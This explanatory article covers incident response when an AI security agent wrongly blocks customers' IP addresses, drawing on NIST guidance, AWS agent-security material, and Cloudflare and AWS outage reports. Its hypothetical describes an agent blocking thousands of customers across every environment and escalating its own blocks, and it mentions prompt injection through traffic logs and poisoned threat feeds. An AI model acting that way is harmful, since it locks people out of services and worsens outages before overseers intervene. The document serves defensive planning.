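# Incident response when an AI agent causes the outage

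## AI agents and the normal course of incident response

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Some companies now let agents defend their networks, and such an agent can take down the service it protects. For example, an online shop might run an agent that watches incoming traffic and blocks attackers. The agent classifies a set of customers' IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections on the internet) as hostile and adds them to the deny list, which makes the firewall refuse their traffic. The shop keeps separate copies of its system, called environments, for development, testing and production, the copy that customers use. The agent can change the firewall in every environment, so the block takes effect in all of them. Customers can no longer log in or pay, although nobody has broken in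 and the agent had permission for every change it made.

Incident response is the organised handling of events that harm computer systems, from preparation to review. Security teams developed it largely to deal with intruders. The shop's outage is an agent-caused incident, meaning one in which an agent's own action does the harm, whether or not an attacker was involved. The operator, the organisation or team that runs the agent and sets its permissions, is responsible for ending the incident. Much of the usual procedure still applies, but some of it is designed to counter an attacker, and an agent-caused incident may not involve one.

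### The parts of an agent, and how much it may do

The language model chooses the agent's actions. The Amazon Web Services post *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes it as a reasoning engine that plans and executes sequences of actions. The model itself only produces text, however. It writes a request, such as "add this address to the deny list", and an ordinary program carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The functions that the model can request are called its tools.

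An AI agent has to present credentials before a firewall accepts its change. An account, key or token used by software rather than a person is called a non-human identity, and AI systems create many of them. Saul (2026), who heads the AWS team that helps customers through security incidents, warned in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that these identities never appear in the inventories incident responders use. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so an agent that has wrongly recorded an address as hostile may well block it again after a person unblocks it.

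How much harm an agent's wrong decision can do depends on its agency and its autonomy, which AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, treats separately. Agency is the range of actions the operator permits and enables, including which systems the agent can reach and what it can do and modify there. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent acts without a person, including whether somebody must approve each step. An agent that can rewrite any firewall rule but needs an analyst's approval each time has high agency and low autonomy. Agency depends on permissions rather than instructions because, as AWS points out, a model has no reliable way to hold itself to a boundary such as "never block customers".

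The matrix sorts agents into four scopes. AWS illustrates them with an agent that books meetings; for an agent that guards a network, the same steps might look like this:

| Scope | What the agent may change | Who starts and approves | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Nothing; it can only read | A person starts each run and makes any change by hand | The agent lists suspicious addresses, and an analyst enters the blocks |
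| 2. Prescribed agency | Systems within its permissions, after approval | A person starts the run and approves every change of consequence | The agent drafts a block and writes it to the firewall once the analyst confirms |
| 3. Supervised agency | Several systems, with its own choice of tools | A person starts the run; no further approval is necessary | An analyst orders the agent to stop a flood of traffic, and it picks and blocks the addresses |
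| 4. Full agency | Anything within the bounds of its design | The agent starts itself; people supervise | The agent watches traffic day and night and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile |

The shop's agent belongs in scope 4, although it can do only one thing. The matrix fits this case poorly because agency and autonomy rise together from one scope to the next, while the damage in the example comes from a single narrow power that affects many customers and systems. Blast radius, which is everything that one identity, change or failure can affect, is a better measure here. For the shop's agent, it includes every customer behind a blocked address and every environment at once.

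At scope 2, an analyst would have had to approve the agent's wrong decision before it reached the firewall, though this would not have guaranteed a better outcome. AWS warns that if every action needs approval, the volume of decisions can overwhelm reviewers until they approve by reflex. It recommends reserving human decisions for high-consequence operations and having systems automatically lower an agent's autonomy when it begins to behave abnormally. At the lowest level, read-only mode, the agent can still observe and recommend but cannot change anything, which is roughly scope 1.

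### The life cycle that responders follow

The standard American reference on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is its current version, revision 3. The order of work is easiest to see in a simple case, such as when a thief has an administrator's password.

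During preparation, before anything goes wrong, the team collects logs, makes and tests backups, and decides who may shut a system down. It may also set up break-glass access, an emergency way into a system that works when the normal way is cut off. For a firewall, preparation can include a never-block list of addresses exempt from automated blocking, and staged rollout, which means applying a change to a small part of a system and extending it only if that part stays healthy.

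Detection begins when somebody notices something unusual, such as logins at an odd hour. The team then checks whether it is an incident and estimates how bad it is, since the same few people have to handle every incident. Nelson and colleagues say that weighing risk and priority is perhaps the most critical decision in the process.

Containment means stopping the harm from growing, before anyone removes its cause or repairs its effects. Here the team does this by locking the stolen account. Some containment measures are crude and cannot stay in place for long, so Nelson and colleagues suggest considering their duration when choosing them. For example, an emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks.

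The team next removes the cause, a step called eradication. It deletes any malware the thief left behind and fixes the weakness that let the password leak. During recovery, the team restores systems from clean backups or performs a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state known to work, and then confirms that everything functions normally. In the review, the team examines what happened, why, and what should change.

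A playbook turns this general order into a written plan for one type of incident, agreed beforehand, that sets out who decides, what they do and in what order. Teams most regret leaving authority vague, and Nelson and colleagues recommend that the organisation's policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down technology. For AI, the plan needs some additional entries. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), written on behalf of In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the US government, lists nine topics for an AI response policy. They include how to reproduce and verify a failure, when to keep watching a system and when to step in, and how to preserve the affected system and its data as evidence. A playbook for the shop would at least name the person who may use the kill switch (a control outside the agent that stops all its actions at once), give the location of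 yesterday's deny list, and assign somebody to tell customers what is happening.

Revision 2 of the NIST guidance, published in August 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this model reflected the conditions of its time, when incidents were relatively rare and narrow and a separate team usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Revision 3, published in April 2025, therefore distributes the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover what used to be preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back into all six functions at any time, including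 before the incident closes.

The new text also drops most of the detailed instruction, arguing that techniques change too often and differ too much between organisations for a single static publication to keep up. An operator who opens it during an outage will find outcomes to aim for, each with a high, medium or low priority, but few concrete steps. Those have to come from the operator's own playbook. Organisations can still use whichever life cycle suits them, and the older four phases are still in use, with Saul organising his advice around them in May 2026.

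### An outage without an attacker

He gave that advice at a workshop that NIST convened on 14 May 2026 because AI systems had become "both targets and sources of risk". At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* to divide AI incidents into two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI, for example by stealing a model or by planting text that leads a model to follow the attacker's instructions (prompt injection). In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without any such compromise. This second category includes misuse of a working model as well as accidents.

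For the attack category, Raunak and Cihon borrowed a working definition from a playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a US government partnership with industry. It covers occurrences that jeopardise "without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that the AI enables or creates, or of the information on them. The shop has certainly lost availability, but the operator gave the agent authority to write to the deny list, and the agent used it. The shop's managers may have understood this only as permission to block attackers, not customers. The firewall does not enforce that distinction, though, and the records will show an authorised account making an authorised change. The definition may also not apply because a shop behind an ordinary firewall is arguably not a system that the AI enables or creates.

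Revision 3 uses an older, wider definition from a 2014 federal statute. It contains the same words about lawful authority but also covers a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law or of the organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. Under this wording, whether the outage counts as a cybersecurity incident could depend on whether the shop already had a rule against, say, changing production without a test. The examples in revision 3 give little help, since all seven describe an attacker's actions.

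The label affects what responders look for. In the shop, nothing looks hostile, and falling sales or angry customers may well alert the team before any security tool does. Nelson and colleagues allow for this in Revision 3, where they count an outside user's complaint about an unavailable service among the reports a team should take seriously.

Containment changes more. Locking the stolen password shut the thief out, but the agent is using valid credentials that nobody stole. Revoking them will stop new blocks but leave the existing ones in force, so customers will remain locked out until someone undoes the changes in each environment. The shop will also lose whatever protection the agent was giving it against real attackers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants said disconnecting a single host, a standard response to malware,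 may not be enough because an agent can reach many tools and connected services. They wanted containment to withdraw the agent's permissions everywhere it holds them. A co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga makes a similar point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, saying that a deployed agent acts through identities, access grants and tokens.

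When an AI agent causes an outage, the underlying fault could be a bad inference by the model, an outdated record, an entry in memory or an overly broad permission, so responders have no malware to delete. The same input also may not produce the same error twice. Brennen estimates that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends that every such system have, before deployment, a short-term plan for containing it in the meantime.

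The shop's agent caused the outage by blocking an address, which is itself a containment measure. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider letting security technology carry out some containment automatically, and the agent is one way of doing that. They also recommend that human handlers be able to choose containment actions by hand, which the shop now needs. They did not have in view a defender's own AI as the source of the trouble. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that revision 3 does not presume that defenders have adopted AI.

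The absence of an attacker does simplify one decision. Against an intruder, a team sometimes delays recovery in order to watch what the intruder does, and no such reason exists for leaving a mistaken block in place. The difficulty is that responders don't know at the outset which kind of case they have. An attacker could have planted text in the traffic records that led the agent to block the shop's customers, and for the first hour this would look just like an unprovoked error. The two categories describe what an investigation concludes, and containment has to start well before that. (A definition of "control incident" that US agencies published in October 2026 has the same property, since, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, it leaves out actions that an adversary induced.)

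It is hard to say how often today's agents fail without an attacker's involvement. Brennen reported that 95 per cent of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The count covers cases that reached the public media, and nearly all of that period predates agents built on language models. Still, it suggests that looking for an attacker will often be the wrong first step in responding to an AI incident.

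Practitioners disagree about how much AI agents change the incident response life cycle. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that the life cycle still applies, but that each phase has a weakness that agents make worse until current plans stop working. In his account, signals move into the model's reasoning, containment must work on permissions, recovery must produce evidence for governance as well as repaired software, and investigators are stuck unless someone captured, before the incident, what they would need to reproduce it. Saul, in the same programme, describes the work as the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new ways of failing, not as a new discipline. Both men speak for companies that sell into this market, and they disagree less than their wording suggests. The shop's case fits either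 account, since the order of work stays the same while the actions under "containment" and "removal of the cause" need rewriting.

NIST has begun that rewriting. Its report on the workshop warns that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that in November 2026 the institute planned to update SP 800-61 for AI. It was considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and, less firmly, a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The shop would need Part B, but even that might not cover its case, because Raunak and Cihon's proposal for this category focuses on harm to national security and public safety.

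## How an agent's wrong IP block arises and spreads

Teams let software block traffic because an attack can do its damage before an analyst reads the alert. For example, a program that tries stolen passwords on the shop's login page may get into some accounts within minutes. Blocking the program's IP address is quick and easy to automate, and firewalls have long done it using fixed rules. An AI agent can also decide cases that no rule covers, and it can get them wrong.

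### The dispute over letting agents act

AWS's *Agentic security* calls for tiered automated response, in which software contains some behaviour at once and leaves the rest to human judgement. The post summarises a chapter that AWS wrote with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that the chapter sends high-impact actions to a person however confident the agent is, but lets low-impact actions go ahead unattended if confidence is high. This rule is hard to apply to IP blocks because their impact varies so much. Adding one entry to the deny list might block a single attacker or several thousand customers, and nothing in the request shows which.

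Waiting for a person's approval can also leave suspicious connections open. Darktrace's *Hola VPN abuse from proxy traffic to malware and cryptomining* describes a device whose behaviour the company's security product flagged as highly unusual. The customer had set the product to act only after confirmation. Darktrace says that in fully autonomous mode the product would have cut the suspicious connections itself. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells that mode. The action would also have affected only one device, so an error would have done little harm.

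Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposes that agents handle the whole first response to faults in running software. He argues that teams set their alert thresholds high because each alert takes an engineer's attention, and so they miss early signs of trouble. An agent could investigate every alert, close the false ones, fix what it can and wake an engineer only for something new. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that already responds first when the company's own build and test systems fail, where a wrong diagnosis mostly inconveniences engineers. Tane is building a company on his idea, and he writes more about faults than attacks. He also wants the agent to present its repairs as code changes for an engineer to accept or reject, though he allows for some automatic fixes. Reviewing an IP block this way would take up the time that automation was meant to save.

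Agents can take over much of the sorting. Cisco, the vendor, reports that at one of its events in 2026 an agent examined 179 security incidents, correctly dismissed 176 as false alarms and passed three to analysts. On these figures, if an agent blocked on every alert without examining it, about 98 per cent of its blocks would be wrong.

Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries that a controller able to handle very varied situations must be complex, and that people struggle to predict what a complex controller will do in a situation it can't handle. Tane expects the agent to call for help at that point, but Hochstein thinks it may keep trying and make matters worse. Responders would then have to sort out both the original fault and the agent's repairs, perhaps while the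 agent is still making more.

This could happen at the shop. Customers' phones keep retrying after the block, and the firewall logs each refused attempt. The agent mistakes the rising count for a stronger attack and blocks neighbouring addresses as well. Hochstein's argument is a forecast. He supports it with air accidents in which automation behaved unexpectedly, but gives no count of such incidents. Still, the loop requires only an agent that treats the effects of its own action as new evidence.

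AWS proposes a middle course, in which an agent earns autonomy one type of operation at a time. At first the agent only recommends actions, and the operator records each recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. If these agree for long enough, people review the agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them in advance, and eventually the agent performs that operation alone. The operator can withdraw this autonomy, and some limits are permanent. The shop might let its agent block single addresses for an hour while an analyst still approves every range. Analysts would then see fewer routine requests, which should make them less likely to approve by reflex. AWS objects to constant approvals partly because they unfairly shift liability onto people whom the process makes likely to fail.

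The record has to be long because the errors that matter are rare. After 300 blocks without a mistake, the shop could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent (a rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). An agent that makes 200 blocks a day could still make two mistakes a day, and one of them might block a mobile network's gateway. If analysts approved the 300 blocks by reflex, the record is even weaker evidence, because they may have missed mistakes.

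### Addresses, ranges and the people behind them

An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of IP address, is a 32-bit number. People write it as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 203.0.113.7. There are 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion.

A firewall rule can apply to one address or a range. Administrators write a range as an address followed by a slash and the number of leading bits that all its members share. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so a range with n shared bits contains 2^(32−n) addresses. A /32 is one address, a /24 is 256, a /16 is 65,536, and a /0 is the entire IPv4 internet. Lowering the number after the slash by one doubles the range. An agent that writes /16 when it should have written /24 makes a two-character error that blocks 256 times as many addresses.

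Counting addresses still understates the number of people affected, because many people can share one address. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so many internet providers, especially mobile ones, put subscribers behind a shared gateway that makes their connections appear to come from its own address. This technique is called carrier-grade network address translation. Company networks, VPNs and proxies can have the same effect. Hundreds or even thousands of people may use one such address, according to Giotsas and Fayed's Cloudflare blog post *One IP address, many users*. If 1,000 people shared each address in a /24, a single deny-list entry for that range would shut out 256,000 people.

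*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured how much traffic arrives this way, using logs for one week of July 2025. The logs came from one of the largest content delivery networks, whose servers answer visitors on behalf of many websites. Fewer than 2 per cent of active IPv4 addresses were "massively shared", but these produced over 40 per cent of the traffic. The figure ranged from 25 to 54 per cent in individual countries, and it rose steadily from January 2024 to October 2025.

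Hsu and colleagues identified shared addresses by the shape of their traffic, because web crawlers and attack programs can also send many requests. One household's requests come in irregular bursts, whereas those of many households add up to a smooth curve that rises by day and falls at night. The researchers used a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve into regular waves, and classed an address as massively shared if its strongest wave repeated every 24 hours and its three strongest waves together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation (R² above 0.7). To check the threshold, they combined traffic from addresses known to serve one subscriber each, and the total passed consistently once it included 75 of them. The test needs only hourly request counts, so an operator could run it on its own logs, although a single shop may get too few visits from any one address for the curve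 to appear.

An agent that looks for unusually busy IP addresses will keep finding gateways, which many people share. Website owners already mistake shared addresses for abusive ones without AI. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited carrier-shared addresses three times as often as others. Yet the median share of automated traffic was nearly the same for shared addresses (4.8 per cent) as for the rest (4.7), and the mean was lower (7 per cent against 13.1). Internet users in Africa are particularly exposed, since providers there rely heavily on sharing and put more people behind each address.

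### Where a block takes effect

A deny list does nothing until some piece of equipment or software enforces it. There are four common places.

| Enforcement point | How it works | Effect of a wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Software on one server refuses connections to that server | Customers lose that server, though others may still answer |
| Cloud firewall | The cloud provider's virtual network discards traffic before it reaches the servers | Customers lose every server behind the rule |
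| Web application firewall | Software inspects each web request, so a rule can cover one page or action | Customers may lose only the login page, or may have to solve a puzzle |
| Content network | Servers around the world refuse the request before it comes near the shop | Customers lose the site wherever they connect |

Blocks at the content network spread fast. Cloudflare's *Override examples* gives one or two minutes for a changed rule to take effect. But some host and cloud firewalls check only new connections, so customers already connected may keep shopping for a while after new customers can no longer connect. This can make it hard to tell when the outage began.

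When a shop uses a content delivery network, its servers receive connections from the network, and the customer's address appears only inside the request. An agent that takes the connection address from the server's logs will see a few addresses sending enormous amounts of traffic. If it blocks them at the cloud firewall, it cuts the shop off from nearly all its customers.

A wrong block can spread to every environment when they share a deny list. Many companies keep a central one because an attacker who tries one system will probably try the next. The firewalls in each cloud account either refer to this list or receive copies from a management program. Once the agent adds an address, development, testing and production all soon refuse it. The agent needs only write access to the list, not permission to change the production firewall, and someone who reviews permissions account by account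 could easily miss this. Central distribution can spread other errors too. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an outage in which an oversized file went out to every machine in the network.

Separate environments, which are meant to stop bad changes in testing, offer less protection against a wrong IP block than one would expect, even when each has its own block list. No customers use the testing environment, so a rule that blocks customers does no visible harm there.

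### How the wrong decision comes about

An agent can block too wide a range after a reasonable observation. For example, it may see four hostile addresses that begin with the same three numbers, wrongly infer that the attacker controls the whole /24, and block it. The attacker has rented only those four addresses, and the other 252 belong to somebody else's customers.

An agent can easily mistake partners for attackers because partners also run programs that send many requests from a few addresses. For example, a payment provider that confirms each purchase to the shop looks much like a bot. Blocking the company's own gateway is even worse, because it locks out the people who would have to reverse the block. This can happen when the security team tests the shop's defences from the office, since the logs then show an attack from the address that all the staff share.

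A sudden change in a customer's behaviour can also prompt the wrong response. Hartman and Fleury, in *How Cloudflare erroneously throttled a customer's web traffic*, describe a case in which an engineer, rather than an agent, throttled a paying customer's traffic. The traffic had doubled to 3,000 requests a second and the data in each request had grown about 25-fold, congesting a network link that others used. The throttling made the customer's website unusable. Support staff did not know why the limit was there and wrongly assumed that the customer had broken its contract. An agent's block will cause similar confusion unless the reason is stored with it.

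Rules that work in testing may fail in production because the traffic is different. Suppose a rule blocks any address that makes more than 100 requests a minute. It works in testing, where every simulated customer has a separate address. In production, 1,000 customers may share the address of one mobile gateway, which exceeds the limit if each customer makes one request every five minutes.

Finally, the agent's information may be false. Many security tools consult threat feeds, which are lists of addresses that other organisations have reported as hostile. An attacker who gets a harmless address onto a feed can cause the agent to block it. An attacker may also be able to trigger a block by sending a burst of failed logins through a mobile provider's gateway, which makes the gateway look hostile. An outdated feed entry can also lead to a wrong block, since providers reassign addresses to new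 customers.

There appears to be no public account of an AI agent wrongly blocking IP addresses in this way. This is only weak evidence that such blocks are rare, because operators have few reasons to publicise a mistake they corrected within the hour, and a customer who gets no response from a website cannot tell why. The closest documented cases involve people and conventional software.

### Cloudflare's storage outage of 6 February 2025

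Cloudflare (2025) describes one such case in detail. An employee handling a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service, should have disabled only that site. Instead, the employee disabled the R2 Gateway, the service through which every request to R2 passes.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | The employee's action disables the gateway |
| 08:14 | Requests to R2 begin to fail |
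| 08:17 | Critical alerts fire, and the on-call engineer starts work a minute later |
| 08:23 | Sales engineers report that customers are seeing errors |
| 08:25 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 08:42 | The R2 team finds the cause in the service's deployment and configuration history |
| 08:46 | The on-call engineer tries to switch the gateway back on, but the internal tool for this depends on R2 |
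| 08:57 | An operations team with lower-level access begins to re-enable it |
| 09:09 | The R2 team redeploys the gateway |
| 09:13 | R2 returns to its normal level of service |
| 10:29 | Cloudflare closes the incident after watching error rates |

All R2 operations failed for 59 minutes, as did all uploads and streaming on Cloudflare's video service. Vectorize, a database for searching by similarity, failed on 75 per cent of queries and on every write. Image delivery still succeeded for 97 per cent of requests because it did not rely on R2 for the stored pictures. Cloudflare also lost up to 13.6 per cent of the log data in deliveries to R2 and up to 4.5 per cent in deliveries to other destinations, so some customers who later investigated that morning would have found gaps. The files in R2 were safe because the storage behind the gateway kept running.

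The team found the cause 28 minutes after the first failures and needed another 31 minutes to restore service. They had no direct way to reverse the action, and the tool they tried to use for the repair had gone down with the service.

Cloudflare blames insufficient safeguards more than human error. Its teams keep separate accounts for development, staging and production to limit how much a change can affect, but nobody had configured the abuse system to recognise those accounts and block actions against them. An existing check prevented staff from accidentally blocking the company's own hostnames, but not from disabling a product. The shop could make the same mistake with a never-block list that covers the firewall but not, say, a tool that suspends customer accounts.

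After the outage, Cloudflare added a check that stops anyone from disabling products in its internal accounts, and it removed the disabling action from the abuse team's screen until better safeguards were ready. It also began work on restricting unusual actions to a smaller group of senior staff and requiring a second person to approve them. It started changing how it creates internal accounts as well, so that protection would no longer depend on each team labelling its accounts correctly. An agent with access to the old tool could have made the same change, and all of these fixes would work against an agent as well as a person.

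### Measured harm to bystanders

Italy's Piracy Shield platform lets copyright holders report the IP addresses and domain names of illegal football streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check the reports first. Like the shop's agent, the platform quickly blocks shared addresses and distributes the blocks centrally, although it blocks servers rather than visitors.

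In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues studied the results using a leaked copy of the list, which the regulator does not publish. They confirmed 10,918 IPv4 addresses through official and commercial lookup pages. They then searched for other websites at those addresses, inspected the ones that answered, and found 510 that had nothing to do with streaming, including sites for a car mechanic, a nunnery and a telehealth programme. Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of these sites. The total of 510 is a minimum, because many affected sites did not answer and the researchers could not classify others. The worst single error came on 1 February 2024, when a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

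The platform launched with no procedure for removing blocks, and affected domains stayed impaired for about 320 days on average. Another 453 addresses went to new leaseholders after being blocked, and 451 of them were still blocked when the researchers checked. A Portuguese hosting company noticed the problem only because it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it asked for a replacement address without learning the reason. The platform also blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to display its notice about blocked sites.

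These figures show that a small number of bad entries can cause most of the harm, and that a block with no end date stays in place after the reason for it is gone. They can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would err, because copyright holders chose the targets.

### Limits to set beforehand

An operator can restrict the agent's blocks in advance. The restrictions belong in the program that carries out the agent's requests, where the language model cannot override them. AWS says its gateway product can inspect the individual parameters of a request. For a block, these would include the address, the size of the range, the duration and the environment. According to Help Net Security, the AWS–SANS chapter says the most important pattern in agent security is to refuse every tool request that no rule expressly permits.

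A never-block list should hold the company's own gateways, its payment provider, its monitoring services and, if it uses one, the content network. The program must check whether a proposed range overlaps the list, because matching text exactly would not show that 203.0.0.0/16 contains 203.0.113.7. Known mobile gateways could go on the list too, but attackers also use them, so the shop would need a milder response for them, such as an extra login check. Sommese and colleagues warn that no such list will be complete, since even operators of critical services may not know everything they depend on.

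Every block should also have an expiry time. The French system for blocking illegal streams has always set one, and Sommese and colleagues think this is probably why it has drawn few complaints about collateral damage. For the shop, a first block might last 15 minutes and a repeat an hour. The firewall or a separate scheduler has to remove expired blocks, because if the agent does it, the kill switch will also stop the removals and the wrong blocks will stay.

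Caps limit how much the agent can do before a person reviews its actions. The shop could let the agent add up to 20 blocks in ten minutes without approval, each covering a single IPv4 address. The program should count addresses rather than list entries, because a single /16 entry covers 65,536 addresses. IPv6, the newer system with far more addresses, needs its own cap because one home or office typically receives an entire /64, as Hsu and colleagues note. Better still, the program could check how many customers logged in from the address during the past day and hold the request if there were more than five. Once the agent exceeds a cap, a circuit breaker can suspend it without human confirmation, as the AWS–SANS chapter recommends.

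Caps limit the agent's defense against a large attack, which may come from thousands of addresses at once. The agent would use up its allowance in seconds, and the shop would then depend on an analyst to raise the cap. An operator that cannot have an analyst available around the clock may prefer a higher cap with blocks that expire sooner, and accept that more customers will occasionally lose access for a few minutes.

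Separate credentials for each environment prevent an agent that works in testing from changing production. They do little if every firewall reads the same central blocklist, because an entry added in testing then reaches production anyway, so each environment also needs its own list. A staged rollout can then copy an entry from one list to the next. The first stage should include a small portion of real customer traffic, since a rise in failed logins or a drop in orders will not show without it.

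Before any of this goes live, the agent can run in a trial mode that logs what it would have blocked. Cloudflare describes a useful variant for its protection against floods of traffic, in which one rule blocks only the clearest attacks while a second, more sensitive rule only logs what it would have caught. For agents that investigate alerts, Tane suggests a two-week trial with read-only access, during which engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The shop can run an even better check by counting how many of the addresses that the agent wanted to block went on to place and pay for orders. It will not learn how the agent reacts to customers who retry after a block, because during the trial their first attempt succeeds.

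## Cloud outages of late 2025 caused by automated changes

In the large cloud outages of late 2025, at AWS in October and at Cloudflare in November and December, conventional software made or spread a harmful change by following rules that programmers had written. No AI agent caused them, although The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage* mentions early speculation about rogue AI. One of the Cloudflare outages involved a machine-learning model that detects bots, but the fault was in a file that the model needed as input.

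Both companies published accounts, often timed to the minute, of how their engineers stopped harmful automation and then repaired the damage. These accounts are useful to anyone who runs an AI agent.

### How AWS's automation emptied a live address record

Late on 19 October 2025, the Domain Name System (DNS) returned no address for DynamoDB's endpoint in AWS's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, and its endpoint is the name programs use to reach it in a given region. DNS translates such names into IP addresses. Without an address, programs cannot connect to the database through that endpoint, even if every server behind it is healthy.

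AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software must keep updating as machines fail or AWS adds capacity. One program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that each list the load balancers (machines that distribute requests among many servers) and how much traffic each should get. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the latest plan to one endpoint after another. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so the others can carry on if one fails.

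As a further safeguard, an Enactor may change an endpoint only while it holds that endpoint's lock, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk (automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The lock prevents two Enactors from writing at the same time, but it does not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. To prevent that, AWS relied on a check that each Enactor made once, before it began to apply a plan.

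On 19 October one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was as follows:

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it, but makes slow progress.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans. Enactor B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. Enactor B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
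4. Enactor A reaches the main regional endpoint and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. Its check is long out of date, and it does not repeat it.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now the live plan, and the endpoint loses all its addresses.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped the sequence, as would a rule preventing the clean-up from deleting a plan in use. An agent's block request can similarly become outdated while it waits for an analyst's approval. The address may have been added to the never-block list in the meantime, so the program that writes to the firewall should repeat its checks immediately before writing.

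The deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan, so people had to repair the endpoint by hand. They took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source of the outage and almost two hours more to restore the records. Howard says part of the delay came from the records' names, which were long random identifiers. Programs handle these easily, but tired engineers had to read them in the middle of the night.

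AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide. Howard says the setup is identical in every region, so the same sequence could have emptied an endpoint outside Northern Virginia. AWS promised to fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before switching the automation back on, but its summary gives no date.

### Why dependent services took hours longer

DynamoDB's own outage ended by 2:40 a.m., once the DNS records had been repaired and outdated answers had expired from DNS caches. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the failure disrupted Amazon's video streaming and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

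| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | The DynamoDB endpoint loses its addresses |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the programs that manage physical servers |
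| 5:28 am | New virtual servers begin to start again |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 am | Network settings again reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 11:23 am | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
| 1:50 pm | The virtual server service works normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program checks each physical machine every few minutes and holds a "lease" on it, and EC2 starts new virtual servers only on machines with a lease. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage and customers could not start new virtual servers. Virtual servers already running were unaffected.

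When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts expired before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Suppose the program can complete 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 10,000 machines need a lease at the same time, about 500 attempts succeed and the other 9,500 expire and rejoin the queue. If the program also spends time on expired attempts, it may complete hardly any, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

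AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several other measures, engineers reduced the incoming work (throttling) and restarted selected managers, which cleared their queues. All machines had leases again by 5:28 am. A second backlog then emerged because another program had to send network settings for all the virtual servers that had started or stopped. New virtual servers ran but could not communicate properly until their settings arrived.

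Health checks then made the outage worse. AWS's load balancing service regularly tests its machines and removes those that fail. It tested new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy machines failed one check and passed the next, and the service kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of machines out of service. Customers got connection errors when the remaining capacity was too small. Engineers switched the failover off, which returned all the healthy machines to service, and switched it back on only after EC2 had recovered.

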